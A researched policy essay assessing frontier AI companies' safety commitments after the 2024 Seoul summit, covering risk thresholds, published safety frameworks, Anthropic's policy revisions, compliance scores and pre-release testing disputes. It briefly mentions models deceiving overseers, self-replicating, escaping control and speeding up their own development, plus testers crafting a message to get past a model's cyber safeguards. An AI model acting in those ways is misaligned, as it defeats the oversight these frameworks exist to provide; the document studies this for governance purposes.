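Defenders of the loose wording usually say that nobody in 2024 knew enough to write anything tighter. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments' emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, in a statement included in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also attributed the variation among frameworks to the early stage of the field.

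*Insights from the AI Action Summit* (Choi and Rogers, 2025) describes a session in Paris where specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers. Participants explained that aviation-style numerical standards are hard to set for frontier AI because the systems keep changing, can be used for almost anything, and have few past incidents to learn from. A fixed pass mark set in May 2024 would also have become outdated, since later models would probably have passed the test so easily that it no longer distinguished dangerous models from the rest.

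Some participants in Paris were unconvinced and pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), written partly in response to commitment II, calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. If the developer in the example suspects that its volunteers are missing some of what the model can do, it should set the limit at 30% rather than wait for a better test.

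Immature science is a reasonable excuse for moving thresholds, but a poor one for the discretion companies kept over outsiders' involvement. A safety institute could repeat the volunteer test, and a government could receive the 58% figure, without any advance in risk estimation. But even the critical forum post acknowledged that it is hard to write commitments about where to set thresholds and which safeguards are adequate. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in Seoul but said in the same statement that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

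### Governments, evaluators and secrets

Under the commitments, a company should consider outside evaluators' results, but it doesn't have to invite evaluators, give them access or wait for them to finish. Commitment VIII requires it to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

Home governments have a somewhat better claim to information, and a company's home is the country where it has its headquarters. Britain has a testing institute but is home to none of the twenty companies, unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from its American parent. Nigeria's government joined the ministers' statement the next day, but it would have no claim to hear about a dangerous Californian model that Nigerians were using. A company may treat either country as a "trusted actor" but doesn't have to.

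Commitment VII lets companies withhold information from the public on two grounds. The first is that publication would increase risk, which is sensible, since a list of the pathogen-planning tasks that the model solved could help someone who wants to cause harm. The second is that publication would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which leaves the company to weigh its own trade secrets against the public's interest in knowing. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, as appropriate.

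Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tries to make this more definite for the period before training starts. Governments had often first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post announcing it. Belfield suggests that a developer could tell them, and in many cases the public:

- when training should begin and end
- how much computing power it will use
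- what the training data contain, such as biological sequences
- how capable the model should be, and whether it may approach a threshold
- how the developer will monitor it during training
- where the computers are, who owns them, how large the cluster is and what powers it
- how the developer will protect them
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Several of these items would help a government check the others. Computing power, the amount of data and the length of training together give a rough idea of how capable a model will be. If the developer in the example reported an enormous training run and a large biology dataset but said it did not expect to approach its threshold, officials would have good reason to ask questions. Anyone could also notice if it promised testers eight weeks and gave them two.

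Belfield argues that this would put little burden on companies, because they already hold all the information and writing it up would cost a small fraction of what a training run does. Security is a more serious objection. To address it, Belfield suggests that the public could learn only whether the developer considers its security good enough to meet the commitments, while the home government learns exactly which measures it has taken. The location of the largest computing sites may be hard to hide anyway, since satellites can pick up features such as gas turbines.

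Dates and computing power are harder, because rivals could work out costs and release plans from them. Sharing them publicly or with governments should avoid the competition-law problems of a private exchange among rivals, but it doesn't remove the commercial risk. Belfield concludes that the benefits and drawbacks must be weighed against one another. Commitment VII had already left roughly that judgment to the company for these items.

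### The thresholds that governments planned to set

On 22 May, a day after the companies' pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union set out their own plans in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They would also define the model capabilities that could create such risks, such as the ability to give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. The statement didn't mention cyberattacks, a particular worry at Bletchley.

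In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would work together to determine where risks became severe. If this had succeeded, the developer in the example could have compared its 50% with a government figure. But the ministers promised only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. China took part in the discussions but didn't sign. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* noted that the statement lacked specificity.

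The OECD and several research organisations then asked people what the thresholds should look like. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* drew 45 participants between July and October 2024. A separate survey went to 379 experts, of whom 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published the results, including these:

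| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| It is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities | 1.13 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
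| Companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disliked company-set thresholds more than anything else in the survey, and the Seoul arrangement comes close to that, since companies set the thresholds after taking whatever advice they find appropriate. But Commitment IV, which amounts to a strict rule against deploying a model whose risk is above the threshold, went further than the experts were ready to endorse. They were neutral on such a rule for risk thresholds, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable, though they moderately favoured a pause when a company lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous capability.

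Private-sector respondents were much less keen on telling an independent public body that a model had exceeded a capability threshold, with an average score of 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else. The survey is biased, because it did not include a question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and 61% of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France.

When experts discussed the early results in November 2024, some raised the more basic question of whether thresholds were the right tool. According to the OECD (2025), they compared thresholds with speed limits, which make sense if danger rises sharply beyond a certain point but may be the wrong tool elsewhere. Their discussion of work for 2025 then settled on scenarios of how AI might develop.

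Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged governments to take the first steps towards standardised thresholds there. Instead, the OECD and Britain's safety institute held a two-hour panel event on 7 February. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear field, but no negotiation between states. Choi and Rogers's account of the session ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that companies' presentations of their safety frameworks were also pushed out of the main summit and into hotels around Paris.

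No shared thresholds followed, and in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues were still arguing for a common minimum that companies could exceed but not undercut. When they tried to set one for biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number, which gives some support to the companies' argument that the science is immature. For cyberattacks, they suggested a minimum that would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network even once, within a fixed limit on how much text the model could process.

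## What do the published safety frameworks contain?

Governments never agreed on shared thresholds, so companies still use the ones they wrote into their own safety frameworks. Most frameworks follow an if-then rule. If a model reaches a stated ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop releasing or developing it.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has since had to apply its lower threshold for biological and similar weapons, which concerns help to people with a basic technical background. If a model crossed that threshold, the company had to switch from a package of safeguards called ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3, which covered both theft of the model and misuse by customers.

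Anthropic made the switch in May 2025, as it recounted when it rewrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It added classifiers, programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. This was a precaution, since the company wasn't sure that any model had crossed the threshold. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models came out before the trials ended.

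Most companies have not written complete if-then rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, describes the steps such a rule needs, drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The developer first sets a risk threshold. It then chooses a measurable sign that a model is becoming dangerous and pairs it with a measurable level of protection, for instance that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the filters succeed. It explains why that protection would keep the risk below the threshold, with a margin for error, and promises to stop if it can't reach that level of protection. None of the twelve companies studied had published a measurable level for its safeguards against misuse, so a reader can often find out when a company will add filters but not how well they have to work.

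### Which companies have published one

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

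The other eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also counts eight. Stelling and colleagues name only six, omitting IBM and Samsung, but they don't list those two as having published a framework either. Their latest text, which mentions events of February 2026, still covers the same twelve companies.

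A company without a published framework may still test its models. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results. Chinese developers also have a template in the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release. The red lines are closer to a stopping rule than anything in the Chinese companies' joint pledges.

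### The nine common elements

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for stronger safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the trained parameters from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse, such as filters | 12 | None |
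| Conditions for halting deployment | When it won't release a model | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation | How testers will bring out all that a model can do | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
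| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside | 12 | None |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 | None |

Only the frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all nine elements. Every company promises some safeguards, oversight and updates to its framework, none of which necessarily delays a product. Fewer promise to halt development or deployment.

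METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a firm promise and a weak one count the same. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at its "Critical" threshold it requires safeguards even during development. METR also counts xAI as having conditions for halting deployment, although xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Meta promises to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk, but its threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model could already do the same, Meta could continue development. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half marks for its policy on halting.

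Security measures for model weights vary just as much. Amazon describes its measures over nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. Google DeepMind matches its thresholds to a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. xAI stated that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details. Companies generally describe protection against theft more precisely than protection against misuse, probably because ordinary cybersecurity already had standards they could use.

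Elicitation matters because a tester who asks a model one plain question may miss what it can do with repeated attempts, extra tools or further training. Microsoft promises to test again at least every six months to account for such improvements. Naver's interval is three months, or shorter if performance increases sixfold.

For oversight, OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results, and OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust that receives its risk assessments. G42 promises a yearly outside audit of its compliance. In the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

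### Thresholds that don't match

The companies also track different dangers. Google DeepMind tracks weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Meta tracks only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's list includes malware and child sexual exploitation, and it explicitly leaves out self-replicating AI because the company considers the research immature. Most companies give no reason for what they leave out.

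Frameworks that cover the same danger set different thresholds for it. Suppose a model could help a student who has taken one biology course produce a known bacterium that is deadly but doesn't spread from person to person. That would reach G42's threshold, which covers people with "only introductory biology experience". It probably wouldn't reach Magic's, which requires that a non-expert be able to make "a viable pandemic agent". Microsoft would also have to assess whether the model helped the student deliver the weapon. If it significantly lowered that barrier too, the model could fall into the highest of Microsoft's four levels.

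Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research look more comparable, because some of them contain numbers.

| Company | When AI research becomes a serious risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause |
| OpenAI (December 2025) | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
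| Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

If AI tools tripled the pace of progress, a developer would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's staff could argue either way about theirs, and Meta's framework doesn't cover such acceleration. A company's announcement that its model is below the threshold therefore means little until the reader looks up which threshold it used, and a foreign government can't use such announcements to compare two companies' models.

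### How the frameworks score

To quantify the differences, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, using a seven-step scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than one that it "may". One researcher first scored risk governance and another scored the remaining three areas, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The four areas count equally towards the total, and the criteria within each area are weighted.

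| Area | Best company | Median | Best practice of every peer combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

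The last column is the most useful because its standard comes from what AI companies already do, rather than from industries with decades of practice. It shows the total for an imaginary company that matched the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could copy Anthropic's risk officer, G42's risk committee and OpenAI's board oversight without any new science. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company scores only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

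One cause of the low marks for analysis is that companies don't say how much risk they accept. Meta scored highest of the twelve for defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, far below where OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts. But neither company states what probability would be too high, so a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster isn't distinguished from a one-in-a-million chance. No company had documented how it would set a tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice.

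Marks for finding unknown risks were lower still. Nine companies scored zero for commitments to look for dangers outside their existing categories, and the other three scored 10%. A company that tests only for weapons and hacking could miss a new danger until it hurt someone. OpenAI had already acknowledged in an early version of its framework that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete, and the framework included a workstream for adding new kinds. Researchers have also published methods for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful behaviour without a fixed list.

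The median score for measures against loss of control, in which a model escapes or resists human direction, was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The research problem is unsolved, so a low score may reflect the companies' honesty, but it also means they have no tested plan for a risk that some researchers consider among the most severe.

### What a score can and can't show

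The scores measure how much a company has committed to in writing, and therefore how much an outsider could later hold it to. They don't measure how safe its models are. A company that ignores a detailed framework scores higher than a careful company with a vague one. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had led people to expect.

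The marks also do not measure whether a commitment is a good one, so a precise rule can score higher than a looser but better one. A clear threshold earns a high mark even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Naver received 90% on the testing frequency criterion for its three-month interval, but Anthropic had given up testing every three months in 2024 because staff were hurrying through evaluations instead of improving them.

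Precise commitments help outsiders notice failures. Anthropic (2026) admits in its version history that it once finished its evaluations three days late. It also admits that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. A three-day delay hardly matters for safety, but nobody could have identified it if the company had promised only to test "regularly".

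Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's researchers disclose that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They also publish the quotations and reasoning behind every mark, so readers can check for bias.

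The 54% figure also has a weakness. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in model capabilities. A company whose models are nowhere near dangerous can promise to stop at a threshold without expecting to have to stop. The same promise would constrain OpenAI or Anthropic much more. This objection hardly applies, though, to appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor.

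### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

The marks also apply only to the versions assessed, because companies keep changing the documents. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. By August, xAI had dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and removed the specific capability thresholds in the February draft. It had also changed "would" to "may" throughout, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the February draft.

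Google DeepMind made its third version vaguer in several places. It replaced two cyberattack thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, with a single general one. For AI research, it replaced its earlier example of a doubling over the 2020–2024 pace with the phrase about historical rates. It also stopped naming the councils that would review decisions. And it added a provision for considering, in deployment decisions, how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar provisions. Companies argue that a fixed standard puts a careful developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead, but if each company measures itself against the rest, one company lowering its standard makes it easier for all the others to lower theirs.

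Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a clear justification for these changes. They may have kept or even improved their internal practices while simplifying the text, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic explained its largest revision at length. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

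Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors do. The policy now has two lists of safeguards. Anthropic plans to implement the first whatever other developers do. The second is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow it alone. Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals on which it grades itself. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports under some conditions.

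Anthropic gave three main reasons. The tests had been too ambiguous to show convincingly that a model had crossed a line, so crossing one didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments, especially the US government, had put competitiveness ahead of safety. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. RAND had judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, wasn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its own higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

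These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is plausible, but any developer can use it, including a careless one, and no one can test it unless a developer pauses.

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises a delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. The promise doesn't cover the case Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic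 also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

Critics see this as giving up the part of the policy that mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contained nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by citing costly decisions, such as aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying the company's Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But without a rule, other companies and governments can't plan around that caution, because Anthropic is free to stop exercising it.

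### Telling revision from retreat

A published explanation helps, but companies can explain changes that weaken a framework as well as changes that improve it. Whether the reason supports the particular change is more revealing. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, it said that rushed tests were poor tests, and a longer interval does address that. In the same revision, it replaced a required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, with informal estimates because it couldn't confidently predict how abilities would grow. That reason is weaker, since poor predictions usually justify a wider margin.

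A company also needs a stronger justification for loosening a rule when the rule is about to apply. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the model. It argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the filters than from theft of the model, and that few employees could steal it. This may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier. The timing of version 3.0 was better, because Anthropic made the change before reaching the levels whose requirements it thought it couldn't meet.

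xAI replaced "would" with "may" and gave outsiders nothing in return. Anthropic replaced its old promise with Roadmap goals, which are not binding, but some are specific enough to check. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding, by January 2027, as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with the rewards the company had offered between April and September for bypassing its biological weapons filters. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the goal wouldn't have stopped a release.

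The threshold for automated AI research has been the most difficult part of the new policy so far. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement but was finding that hard to define.

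METR then examined the company's August Risk Report, with access to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact, and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk remain secret.

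According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told American securities regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

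Version 2.2 barred Anthropic from continuing past a comparable threshold without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 requires it to delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies. It must also get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information.

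## Have companies kept their promises?

METR could closely examine Anthropic's threshold for automated research because Anthropic showed it unpublished data. For most promises, outsiders rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, along with two scoring exercises and several public disputes. On that evidence, companies have kept many of their promises but have been much less reliable on those that could delay a release.

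### Scores for the White House commitments

Companies have had the longest time to act on the pledges they made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all sixteen signatories. They used the pledge's wording to divide its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats.

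A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

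The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so the two-month head start probably made little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Inflection also signed in July but scored only 37%, which supports their explanation. The other six July signatories took the top six places, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work.

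| Commitment | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on social risks | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

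The top figure is inflated because companies that don't make audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The bottom row has two sets of figures because the researchers gave Palantir no marks in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

The averages conceal wide differences between indicators. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered every danger named in the pledge. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

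### What a score based on disclosure misses

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish proof of what they did. Suppose a company keeps its model weights on isolated machines, gives only a dozen engineers access to them and monitors those engineers for signs of theft, but never says so publicly. It would score zero for protecting model weights, the same as a company that left them on a shared drive. A low score therefore shows only that the public can't confirm the company kept its promise.

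Companies have good reasons to keep some security details private, since they could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months, listing what they have done about each commitment. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions.

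The scores can also be too generous. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The method also can't show whether signing changed anything, because a company that had used red teams for years before the pledge would get the same point as one that started because of it.

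### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers safety practice more broadly. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas that range from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Five companies also answered the institute's 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

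| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's fall is tiny, and elsewhere in the same document the institute still gives the company a C+, which is worth 2.3. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are larger, but the two editions aren't perfectly comparable. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and for the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the survey. Reviewers also had new reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of minors.

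These grades don't show whether companies kept their word, since reviewers gave Mistral and Z.ai some credit simply for signing the Seoul commitments, even though neither has a published framework. The findings on testing are more useful here. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. No other company disclosed anything about that timing, so OpenAI's rivals may have done the same or worse.

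The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has a policy position of its own. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could keep all its promises and still lose marks for disagreeing with the statement. The effect on the overall grade is probably small, since this is one of ten indicators in a single area. One of the seven reviewers also runs Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its safety rules.

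### Early access for Britain's testers

Disputes over particular models show in more detail how companies behave, but they are a skewed sample because critics scrutinize famous companies most and reports published on time rarely make the news.

One of the earliest disputes concerned Britain. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to their models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. After the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak said governments and leading AI companies had committed to work together on testing new models before release.

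By late April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without first sharing them with Britain's new AI Safety Institute. Only Google DeepMind had given it access before release, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter summarising Politico's reporting. Anthropic's releases included Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The British government thought companies had firmly agreed to it. China Daily, relaying a Financial Times report, quoted a spokesperson who called access for this testing "one of the key agreements companies signed up to" at the summit. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said companies had agreed to it.

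The published statement on testing is too vague to establish exactly what the companies promised. They may have promised more in discussions than anyone wrote down, or Sunak may have described a general agreement as a firm one.

Access later improved at OpenAI, which gave the British and American institutes early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. The British testers took about ten hours to develop a single message that could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, though it often needed repeated attempts. Google DeepMind, the company that had cooperated in 2024, gave the British institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it in March 2025.

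### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

That release led to a second complaint. In Seoul, Google had promised to publish how it was carrying out its commitments and to explain how outsiders took part in its risk assessments. In 2023 it had also promised the White House a report on every major new model more powerful than any existing one. Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, since Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

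Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report and within days made it available to all its free users. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. Google published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in abilities such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in those pages but didn't name them.

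In an open letter on 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, sets out the accusation in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its testers and say when they worked.

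Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said the model's outside testers included Britain's institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after release.

Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the Seoul commitments. The signatories set no date for publishing results, didn't define deployment and didn't promise to name testers. If Google had finished its own tests before 25 March, it also kept the promise to assess the model before deployment. But the word "experimental" is a poor excuse for not reporting on a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and the promise gives the public very little if a company can avoid reporting by changing a label.

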